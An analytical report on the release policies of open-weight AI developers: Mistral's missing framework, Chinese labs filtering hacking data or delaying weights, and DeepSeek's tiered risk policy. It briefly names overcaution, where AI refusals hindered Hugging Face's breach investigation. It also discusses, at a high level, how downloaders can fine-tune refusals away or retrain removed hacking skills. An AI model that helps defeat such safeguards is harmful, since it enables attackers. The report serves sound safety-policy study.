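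Deployers can take on that responsibility only if they know how the model behaves. Mistral launched Medium 3 with fourteen scores on tests of ability in subjects such as programming and mathematics, but Stanford CRFM found no published evaluation of the model's risks. Microsoft's catalogue entry for Large 2 didn't include a risk evaluation either. A hospital or bank wanting to add suitable safeguards would have had to find the model's weaknesses itself.

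### Where a framework might be

Mistral promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a frontier safety framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, listed Mistral that February among the companies that had not fully kept their promises. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed the twelve companies with published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025, updated that December), and Mistral was not among them.

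Mistral also publishes regulatory documents on a part of its website called the "AI governance hub". In May 2026, the hub's page on the Medium 3 family, which includes Medium 3.5, gave release dates and legal classifications but no framework. In June, the page on Large 3 gave the same kind of information and included a downloadable documentation file. The hub also has summaries of Mistral's training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gave one of these summaries a C for transparency, partly because the summary did not list the websites Mistral had used.

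None of this proves that Mistral has no framework. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which a developer can send a framework to regulators without publishing it in full, and it may have added documents to the hub when it released Large 4. But someone outside the company who put the six questions to its public record would get these answers:

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Which risks? | No complete list. Mistral has promised tests for child sexual abuse material and reported refusals of hacking requests. |
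| What capability threshold? | None for Medium 3 as of December 2025, and none established since. |
| What testing of the weights? | A refusal test of Large 4's built-in guardrails. No sign of adversarial fine-tuning. |
| What baseline? | Refusal rates of other open models. None established for the harm a release could add. |
| Who decides? | No review body for Medium 3 as of December 2025, and none established since. |
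| What happens after a failure? | For child abuse material, changes to models that Mistral hosts. No rule established for publishing weights. |

Mistral's commitment on child abuse material comes closest to a release criterion, though it specifies no score that a model must meet. Mistral promised to test its models throughout development for their ability to produce such material, and to use the results to improve them. It also promised to reassess models it already hosts and to fix them as a condition of keeping them on its platform. It cannot do this for weights that other people hold, so testing before release matters more for open models.

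DeepSeek later required its ethics committee to approve any model that matches the best open models in a risk area. Under a similar rule at Mistral, Large 4 would probably have needed approval based on CyberGym-E2E, where it tied with MiMo-V2.6-Pro and beat DeepSeek's own model. Based on the Cyber Index, where it trailed two open models, it might have been released without approval. To be clear, such a rule would have to specify which test to use.

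### When the deployer is the attacker

The most serious objection to leaving moderation to deployers is that criminals can download a model and deploy it themselves. A bank adds filters because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity, but someone building an extortion tool has no such motive and will ignore a tutorial on guardrails.

A clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* forbids customers from using Mistral's products to create malware and from circumventing the products' safety filters. Mistral can enforce this policy only on its own servers, and people who download its models under Apache 2.0 don't have to promise not to misuse them.

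Mistral came closest to disclosing its reasons and safeguards in the Large 4 announcement, which cites built-in refusals and the needs of defenders. Refusals stop people who are merely curious or impulsive, but they are weak protection against someone determined. Mistral presents the ability to customise its models as a benefit, but it also lets users train the refusals away. Cost is a further obstacle to misuse, since even the compressed version of Large 4 needs four of Nvidia's expensive data-centre processors, although a well-funded group could buy or rent them.

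The argument about defenders is stronger. Attackers and defenders both want to find flaws, but defenders also need to patch them, and Large 4 can help with that. Many defenders cannot send sensitive code to an outside service, and Booz Allen mentioned the value of running the model where a client's data must stay. The refusals Hugging Face met while investigating its 2026 break-in show that excessive caution can also do harm. Other open models already had similar hacking ability, so Large 4's release probably gave attackers little new.

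How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders act. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, and a company may run thousands of programs and take months to update some of them. The argument also applies only to software. If a future Mistral model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, giving hospitals the same model would not protect their patients the way a patch protects a computer, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a program. Mistral would need a different reason to publish those weights.

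## How did Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent decide which weights to publish?

Mistral addressed Large 4's hacking risk by training it to refuse malicious requests. Four large Chinese developers took other steps in the second half of 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing a model's weights for two weeks to do security work. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba said they had kept material about attacks out of their models' training, and Alibaba did not publish the weights of its new flagship. Each company explained its decisions mainly in a launch announcement, so outsiders know a fair amount about what it did to one model but very little about how it will decide on the next.

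### Alibaba's open families and closed flagships

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, develops Qwen, which The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* calls the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models. Between 2023 and September 2025, the company released more than 300 open models, including its Wan models, which generate visual media. People had downloaded the open models over 600 million times and used them to build more than 170,000 others, according to company figures in Alam Rakamy's *Alibaba Cloud Unveils Strategic Roadmaps for the Next Generation AI Innovations*.

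Alibaba usually kept its largest models out of this collection. It began a line called Max in January 2025. For a year and a half, it offered each Max model only through its own app and API, while publishing the weights of smaller related models.

| Max model | Launch | Its weights | Smaller open models of the same generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Private | Qwen3-VL, Qwen3-Omni and others |
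| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | April 2026 | Private | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Private | None established |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Public | Qwen3.8-27B |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Private | Promised "soon" |

Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters, and an early version ranked third on a public leaderboard, ahead of one version of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. The AI Track's *Alibaba Releases Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, Its Most Powerful AI Model Yet* describes Alibaba's April 2026 flagship as hosted and proprietary. For Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba also did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

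Alibaba does not seem to have presented keeping its largest models private as a safety rule. It could work as a rough one, since the largest models tend to be the most capable, but size is becoming a poor guide to capability. Qwen3.8-27B ranked third among open-weight models on a composite of ability tests, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, although it can run on a consumer's own machine. A developer worried about misuse would have to test its small models too.

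In August 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and planned to publish the weights a week later. Quartz (2026) described this as the first time the company had opened a model of that scale. Alibaba attached a custom licence but had no technical report or model card ready at launch. Developers normally use these documents to describe their tests and a model's known faults.

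*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* calls the release a strategic shift and notes that Moonshot and Z.ai had been trading the lead among open models while Alibaba kept its best ones private. Regaining that lead would be an ordinary business reason to publish. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.7-Max private because it was dangerous, one would expect it to explain why a more capable successor was safe to release a few months later, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

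### What Alibaba said about Qwen4-Max

Alibaba published the weights of only one flagship before withholding those of the next, Qwen4-Max, which it launched through its API on 16 November 2026. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* quotes a promise in the press release that smaller open-weight Qwen4 models would follow "soon", with no names, sizes, licence or date. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same number as the flagship Alibaba published in August, so size alone cannot explain why Alibaba withheld its weights.

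Alibaba gave more detail about safety for Qwen4-Max than it had for earlier flagships. According to *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (Singh, 2026), the company sorted training data by the purpose of each task, keeping material on finding and repairing software flaws and removing material on attacks. It also added security checks to the model's programming training so that it would write code with fewer vulnerabilities, and trained it further to reduce the risk that it would help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

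ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026) reports that Alibaba's internal experts judged the model to have become substantially better at cyber defence, with "significantly stronger" protection against offensive use. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* reports that internal evaluations also found no evidence that the model would greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card by the time of TecAdmin's article, so readers could not examine the tests behind either conclusion or tell whether "significantly stronger" meant a large drop in hacking ability or a modest rise in refusals.

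Alibaba does not appear to have said why it withheld the weights, and its safety findings are a reason to publish them. If the model is worse at attacks and adds little to what a dangerous user can do, it is a better candidate for publication than Qwen3.8-Max was. Alibaba seems to have announced the private weights and the new safeguards as separate facts, but news reports mentioned them close together, which may lead readers to think that one explains the other.

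### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, by contrast, gave a safety reason for delaying the release of its weights. It launched GLM-5.3 through its own products and API on 14 August 2026, but said it would hold the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before.

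Z.ai had set out to build this ability. It let the model practise security tasks in controlled environments, and the results improved faster than the company expected. It published the scores, including the ones on which it trailed Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use:

| Test | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
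| ExploitBench | Turning flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Attack-development tasks completed | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | Attack-development tasks completed | 39 | 130 | 247 |

These are Z.ai's own measurements, but they are much more informative than a general assurance. The model already matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The larger change from GLM-5.2 was in exploiting them, which matters more to an attacker.

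Z.ai also looked for flaws that needed fixing before the release. Working with Chinese security teams, it found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high severity. It set up a public ledger to track them. At launch it had disclosed 53, about 2%, and was keeping details of the rest private while it notified the projects, according to MyBigPlunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*.

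Warning the projects first is a sensible use of a delay, because it gives defenders a head start. Two weeks is short, though, since many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who have to confirm a flaw and write a patch before users can install it. The ledger counts public disclosures, so some of the remaining projects may have fixed their flaws quietly. But anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could also use it to look for flaws in software outside the 269 projects.

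During the delay, Z.ai shared the model with selected security partners. It promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. It also described systems that screen requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai published the weights about two weeks after launch, as planned. The screening and monitoring work only on Z.ai's servers, and the trusted access programme can restrict downloaded copies only if Z.ai removed the sensitive functions from the published weights. Z.ai does not appear to have said that it removed any.

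That left GLM-5.3's own refusals. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic later found it could weaken them while leaving most of the model's abilities intact.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts these temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of attacks. Z.ai disagrees with that approach, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed companies.

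Z.ai attached one unusual condition to the published weights. Some companies that sell access to the model and exceed a revenue threshold must go through a Z.ai security review, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. Unlike the commercial clauses in xAI's and MiniMax's licences, this condition concerns security. It could prevent a large hosting company from offering the model carelessly, but it doesn't apply to someone who runs a private copy for an attack.

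Like Mistral with Large 4, Z.ai set a release date before it finished work on the model. It did not publish a score or a number of unpatched flaws at which it would have waited longer.

### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and is one of the largest open models of the year. The company soon released the weights, a technical report and some of the software needed to run such a large model, according to The Decoder. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed.

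Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro, which it announced that October, worse at hacking. Teaching a model to refuse leaves the skill in place. A model that never practised writing attacks may instead agree to write one and produce code that doesn't work, and a downloader has to supply the missing training to get a good attack.

Moonshot found security material in two stages of training. One was mid-training, when a developer trains a model on selected text after the long first stage. The other was reinforcement learning, where the model had been solving vulnerability-research tasks. The company removed the material from both stages and kept general programming, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The article does not mention the first stage. Text used in that stage usually includes security manuals and discussions of past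 attacks, so K3.1 Pro may still contain a good deal of theoretical knowledge about hacking.

Moonshot measured the effect of the restrictions by comparing K3.1 Pro with a similar model trained without them. On an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro 81.0%. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports both figures and notes that nobody had independently verified them.

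If the scores are simple success rates, the restrictions doubled the share of failures, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept about nine-tenths of the unrestricted model's success rate, and Moonshot acknowledged that it still beat its predecessor. By this measure, an attacker choosing between Moonshot's open models would have done better with the restricted new one than with the unrestricted old one. This is probably due to general improvements in programming and reasoning, since hacking depends heavily on both.

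The company also came closer than the other three to stating a release criterion. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The word "absolute" implies a comparison with all models, including closed ones, which makes the threshold lenient. A model could meet it while far exceeding every downloadable model at hacking, as long as it fell just short of the best system in any lab. DeepSeek's later policy also applies extra scrutiny to models that match the best open ones, so it would catch such a model earlier.

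Moonshot called this an aim. It did not say which test defines the frontier, who makes the comparison, or what happens to a model that fails. But it did publish scores with and without the restrictions, a comparison that other developers could copy. Such a pair of scores shows how much a safety measure accomplished and how much ability remained. Moonshot planned to publish the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November.

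### Tencent's preview and its restricted successor

On that day Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, launched Hy4. It said it had trained the model on defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but had left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. Internal specialists tested the model and found no sign that it was more likely to help users break into software, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

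Tencent also reported that Hy4 knows biology well but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with safeguards against cyber misuse*. Tencent concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. It is useful to separate knowing facts from planning laboratory work, because a person can look facts up elsewhere. How far Hy4's weakness in experimental design limits misuse depends on the details of the test, and Tencent promised to release a report on its safety testing along with the weights. At launch, Hy4 was available only through Tencent's own services.

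Willison (2026) recorded that Tencent had already released the weights of an earlier version, Hy4 preview, on 29 August, and that it had 770 billion parameters, compared with 295 billion for Hy3 in July. In *Hy4 Preview*, the page that accompanied the weights, Tencent warned that the model spent too long reasoning about complex tasks and checked its own work too much, and wrote that it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks". The page's contents list had headings for productivity, deployment and fine-tuning, but none for safety.

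Releasing a model early is a reasonable way to find ordinary bugs but a poor way to find out whether it is dangerous. If the preview was good at hacking, restricting Hy4 in November did not affect the copies people had downloaded since August.

The effect of the restriction also depends on how Tencent used the preview. Tencent had written in August that it saw room for more work on every stage of the model's training. If it continued training the preview's weights, Hy4 would have started with whatever security knowledge the preview had, and leaving attack material out of the later stages would only have avoided adding to it. If Tencent started again from an earlier point with filtered data, the effect could be much larger. The promised safety report would be the natural place for Tencent to explain which it did and to compare the two versions on the same hacking tests.

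### Would the reductions survive retraining?

A restricted model gives immediate protection against ordinary downloaders, but its protection against someone willing to retrain it depends on how much work it takes to restore the missing ability. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba do not appear to have published any test of this. Moonshot's two scores compare finished models, so they don't show how much of the gap a few weeks of training on hacking tasks would close.

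Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 but expanded the later training, with more practice environments, tasks and computing power. This raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Moonshot cut the same kind of training material from K3.1 Pro, so the result is indirect evidence that it chose a sensible place to cut. It also suggests that a capable team with K3.1 Pro's weights could add the practice later and recover much of the ability.

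Such a team would need far more resources than someone who only wants to remove refusals. It would have to build environments where the model attempts attacks and a program checks whether they worked, then pay to run a model with trillions of parameters through them many times. Most criminals could not do this, but a government agency or a company with a large computing budget could, and the company might then share the result. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson that removing attack material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect", and that no known method removes the risk completely.

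Restrictions like these also hinder defenders. Tencent left out material on testing systems for weaknesses, which companies hire security professionals to do. Defenders often write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real and deserves an urgent fix. If a model can spot flaws but cannot test them, defenders will have more false alarms to check by hand. Moonshot itself argued that open models help more organisations inspect their own software. That benefit will shrink somewhat if its restrictions work.

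Moonshot is well placed to run the missing experiment because it already has an unrestricted model, which scores 90.5%. It could retrain K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks until it matched that score, then report how much data and computing power the retraining took. The restriction would be a minor obstacle if retraining cost a few thousand dollars, but Moonshot would have a strong argument for publishing restricted weights if it cost nearly as much as building the ability from scratch.

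### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reported that nine leading Chinese developers had published safety test results for 3.6% of the 857 models they had released, according to Kiến Thức. That is about 31 models.

The percentage depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a model and as a safety result, and Kiến Thức defines neither. Developers often publish one model in several sizes, each in a base version and a version that follows instructions. If a company released ten such versions but safety results only for the largest, SemiAnalysis could count ten models with results or one out of ten. Alibaba had released more than 300 open models by September 2025. If the 857 include most of them, Alibaba's habits strongly affect the overall percentage.

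A count of releases also gives a minor model the same weight as a flagship, though few people would worry if a small image generator was released without a biological weapons test. The figure is good evidence that publishing safety results was rare, but it doesn't show how many of the most capable models lacked them. A separate percentage covering only each company's strongest open model would be more informative, and there would be few enough cases for readers to check.

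A model may have been tested even if no results were published for it. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models, nine from Qwen, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one as "controllable" risk, three as low and nine as medium, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But it anonymized most of the results, so a hospital choosing between a Qwen and a GLM model could learn that some Chinese models had done badly, but not whether its own choice was one of them.

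SemiAnalysis published its count before Tencent and Alibaba announced their November models. Those launches would not necessarily have changed it much. Both companies announced conclusions, and the count is so low that treating a sentence in a press release as a published result could change it.

### Safety, business or export law

Ding and Anderson link the restricted models to a third possible motive. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI tools for certain kinds of attack. The draft would also let China restrict overseas use of "world-leading" language models. A company that expects such rules might weaken a model's hacking ability, or keep its weights in China, to avoid needing permission.

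The timing makes this explanation less convincing for some of the decisions. Z.ai announced its delay in August, two months before the proposal. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about a week after the proposal, but removing material from two stages of training takes much longer than that for a model of its size. Moonshot must therefore have decided to do it before the draft became public, though it may have known the proposal was coming. Alibaba's training restrictions probably also took more than the few weeks between the draft and the launch, but a company can decide to keep weights private as late as launch day.

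Even so, export law does not fully explain why Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. The company still offers its flagship model abroad, selling access from Singapore and Virginia. Publishing the weights would have been more permanent than selling access, and lawyers may have advised against it, but Alibaba has not said so.

The business explanation has more evidence behind it. Alibaba had kept its Max models private since January 2025, except for Qwen3.8-Max, and that was long before it advertised restrictions on hacking. It charges customers $1.50 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they send to Qwen4-Max, compared with $2.50 for Qwen3.7-Max. If the weights were public, other cloud companies could host the same model and compete on price without having paid to train it. Alibaba also encrypts part of the reasoning the model returns to customers, possibly to stop rivals from learning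 from it.

Chinese companies' need for openness may also be changing. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, and a company that cannot serve every customer itself can still spread its models by letting others run them. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, leaves open whether China's open approach is a real preference or an adaptation to such limits. Alibaba is now designing its own chips and aims to build 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. It will gain less from giving its best model away as it becomes able to serve more customers itself.

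Safety could still have played a part. A company that feared misuse might also keep its largest model private, filter its training data and publish smaller versions, so these actions fit both explanations. The sacrifices each company made are a better guide to its motives. Moonshot gave up nearly ten points on a test that customers might care about, and published the loss. This is fairly good evidence that it wanted a less dangerous model, whether for its own reasons or to satisfy officials. Z.ai gave up much less by delaying, because it could sell access to GLM-5.3 throughout the two weeks, and warning that a new model is almost too good at hacking is also an effective way to advertise it.

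Keeping Qwen4-Max closed may have cost Alibaba nothing, since it can charge for every use of the model. If Alibaba publishes the weights as soon as Qwen5 replaces the model, without new tests, its main reason for withholding them was probably commercial. If it keeps an outdated Qwen4-Max private and cites a test result as the reason, the evidence for a safety motive would be much stronger. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking ability, and soon their biological ability, would reach a threshold where they could do real harm. Neither Tencent nor Alibaba appears to have published where it would set that threshold.

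## What did DeepSeek disclose, from R1 to its December 2026 release policy?

Tencent and Alibaba tried to limit their models' hacking ability, but neither appears to have said how much would keep it from publishing a model. DeepSeek addressed this question on 3 December 2026, in a policy on severe risks. By then it had been publishing the weights of strong models for almost two years while disclosing little about how it assessed their dangers.

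### R1 and the first safety results

DeepSeek began in July 2023 as part of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, as the user handbook *DeepSeek完全实用手册* (路, 邓 and colleagues, 2025) records. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of steps before it answers. The China researcher Matt Sheehan, in a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025), rated it roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 from the previous September. He attributed the shock R1 caused to how quickly, cheaply and openly DeepSeek had caught up. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* records that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January.

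DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence. ConductAtlas (2026) lists commercial use, modification, distribution and private use among the things the licence allows, so cloud companies could sell access to R1 without involving DeepSeek. Users have to keep the copyright and licence notices.

Frevana's *Implementing Enterprise LLM Guardrails* puts the full R1 model at 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer to run. DeepSeek also released smaller versions made by distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. These have some of R1's reasoning ability and run on much cheaper machines. Distillation complicates any later decision to withhold weights, because a company can keep its largest model private and still pass some of that model's abilities to a small open one.

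DeepSeek published more about safety in September 2025, when *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an unsigned online summary of the safety material, describes the risk controls around the model, which filter by keyword and use a model to review risks. It also describes tests on six standard safety benchmarks and on DeepSeek's own test set, which has 28 categories in four areas. According to the summary, R1 performed about as well as other leading models on the standard benchmarks, but its handling of intellectual property still needed work.

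This was a real disclosure, but it came eight months after DeepSeek released the weights. The risk controls are part of DeepSeek's own service, and benchmarks like these mostly count unsafe answers, so the results show little about what someone could do with R1 after retraining it.

DeepSeek may have tested for more serious dangers in private. That September, Chow reported in the South China Morning Post, citing one unnamed person, that the company had run internal evaluations of "frontier risks", meaning significant threats to public safety and social stability. Chang and Hsiao add in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the scope and timing of the evaluations were unknown. If the report is right, DeepSeek knew more about its models' risks than it published. Outsiders could not tell whether any result would have stopped a release.

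### V4 and V4.1

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to the company's transparency page, as cited in Dong's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*. The finished V4 Pro followed in August. OhmyNews' *딥시크, AI에이전트 시대의 룰메이커가 될 것인가* reports that it has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion at a time. It scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of practical software development, compared with 12.8 for the preview. A safety assessment of the preview would have been a poor guide to the finished model, although DeepSeek called both V4.

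DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash in September and updated it on 17 October, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* (2026). The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the safety group Fangcun tested the update without DeepSeek's help.

DeepSeek also commissioned an outside assessment of the August version of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. Concordia published its report on 25 November, more than three months after DeepSeek released that version. This was too late to affect the release decision, though the assessment could still inform users and help with the next model.

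### How the policy works

DeepSeek calls the 12-page policy a summary in its Chinese title, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives in full, so the company may use a longer version internally. A model approved for the website or API needs a separate risk assessment before its weights can be released. Exame quotes DeepSeek as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and on what conditions.

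According to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, DeepSeek asks three questions in order for each risk area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question with deception, explaining that a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so presents a different risk from one that is also inclined to.

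DeepSeek then compares the model's abilities with two sets of reference models, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models. The result determines the level:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight reference model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without guardrails, and committee approval. DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages. |
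| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the analysis estimates how close a release would come to it. For each possible harm, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, along with how uncertain the estimate is and why. It also records how much the release would add to existing risk, and what it calls the "cumulative contribution". Recording the cumulative contribution could address the problem of many small increases in risk adding up, if the committee takes it seriously.

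The six questions for a release criterion get these answers:

| Question | DeepSeek's answer |
|---|---|
| Which risks? | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control |
| What capability threshold? | The best open-weight model for L2 and the frontier for L3, in each area |
| What testing of the weights? | Tests without service-layer safeguards. No adversarial fine-tuning test established. |
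| What baseline? | Other companies' models, together with red lines that rest mainly on expert judgement |
| Who decides? | An internal ethics committee for L2 and L3. No decision-maker established for L1. |
| What happens after a failure? | DeepSeek does not go ahead with that release. It can pause, switch to another version or remove dangerous abilities. |

### One model, three levels

To illustrate the procedure with invented numbers, suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model and runs one test in each risk area. Each test is scored out of 100, and a higher score means the model is more able to cause harm.

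| Risk area | Best open model | Frontier | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 85 | 78 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 75 | 52 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 65 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

If DeepSeek averaged the four scores, the model would score slightly above the best open model and well below the frontier, which would make it L2 overall. The average would hide its unusually strong capability for manipulation, which comparing each area separately reveals.

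DeepSeek might be able to offer the model on its website quite soon, with its filters in place. Releasing the weights requires more work. For hacking, DeepSeek has to complete a red-line analysis, test the model without guardrails and get the committee's approval. For manipulation, it must also document a safety margin. If it can't, it could train the model to be less manipulative until the score falls to 60, which would lower manipulation to L2, or it could publish a different version and keep the original on its servers.

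Now suppose DeepSeek waits a month. Meanwhile, a competitor publishes the weights of a model that scores 80 for hacking, and a closed lab launches one that scores 75 for manipulation. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 for hacking and L2 for manipulation, so it no longer needs a documented safety margin in any area, although the model itself has not changed.

Marginal risk is a good argument for the first of these changes, since attackers can now download a better hacking model from someone else. It doesn't justify the second, because the closed lab hasn't released its weights. A person who wants to run a manipulative model without supervision has no more models to choose from than a month earlier, so publishing DeepSeek's weights would add as much risk as before. Defenders may benefit from the new closed model, but probably not enough to offset that risk.

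The L3 threshold therefore rises whenever a closed lab makes progress, even if the public can't download anything new. DeepSeek could fix this by setting the threshold at the frontier's scores on a given date and raising it only after showing that the danger had fallen. Its red lines may partly address the problem, since they need not change as other labs' models improve. But the published accounts mention red-line analysis only for L2 and L3, so a model that falls to L1 may avoid it. DeepSeek does say that it will not release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable.

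### V4 Pro and a half-point difference

Real scores can be much closer together than the invented ones. OhmyNews reports that V4 Pro scored 83.3 in August on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1. Z.ai reported a score of 83.8 on the same test for Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model. V4 Pro would therefore have reached L3 on this test if Fable 5 represented the frontier, but would have fallen just short if Mythos 5 did.

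Z.ai then published the weights of GLM-5.3, for which it had reported 84.5. V4 Pro would then have been weaker than the best open model, which is the definition of L1. So V4 Pro could have been rated at the top or the bottom of the scale, depending on the week it was rated and who chose the reference models.

DeepSeek defined its levels on the assumption that the best open model trails the frontier, but GLM-5.3 was ahead of Mythos 5 on Z.ai's figures. A model scoring 84 would have beaten Mythos 5 but not GLM-5.3, so it would have met the definitions of both L3 and L1. The obvious solution is to apply the stricter level, but the published accounts of the policy don't mention a rule for such cases.

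The example is limited because DeepSeek had not published the policy in August, different companies may have run CyberGym differently, and a half-point gap could easily be chance. DeepSeek would also presumably use several hacking tests. On ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 by more than 20 points, so a model's level would be much clearer there. The results will depend heavily on which tests and reference models DeepSeek chooses, and it could make the policy considerably more useful by publishing both lists before it tests its next model.

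### What "may not proceed" commits DeepSeek to

In English, the L3 condition is that an open-weight release "may not proceed" without an internally documented safety margin. This can mean either that the release is forbidden or that it might not happen. Two news articles, Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) and Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак*, used the second meaning and reported that DeepSeek might hold such a model back.

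The Chinese wording, which IT之家 gives as 不得 ("must not"), is stricter. The online summary of 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) says "in principle must not", but the article itself states the ban without that qualification. DeepSeek has therefore barred itself from publishing an L3 model unless it finds a safety margin.

The exception is very broad because DeepSeek judges the margin itself and has published neither a minimum size nor a unit for measuring it. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still at an early stage. That admission is candid, and relying on judgement is probably unavoidable for a risk such as loss of control, because experts disagree about what to measure. DeepSeek could give a number for hacking, which is easier to measure.

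DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy. According to Delo.ua, the company describes the limits as a precaution while global rules remain unsettled, and plans to revise them as expert views and international agreements develop. It has good reason to revise a first attempt, but if it changed the L3 condition just before releasing an L3 model, the condition would have had no effect. DeepSeek could prevent this by promising to publish changes some months before applying them.

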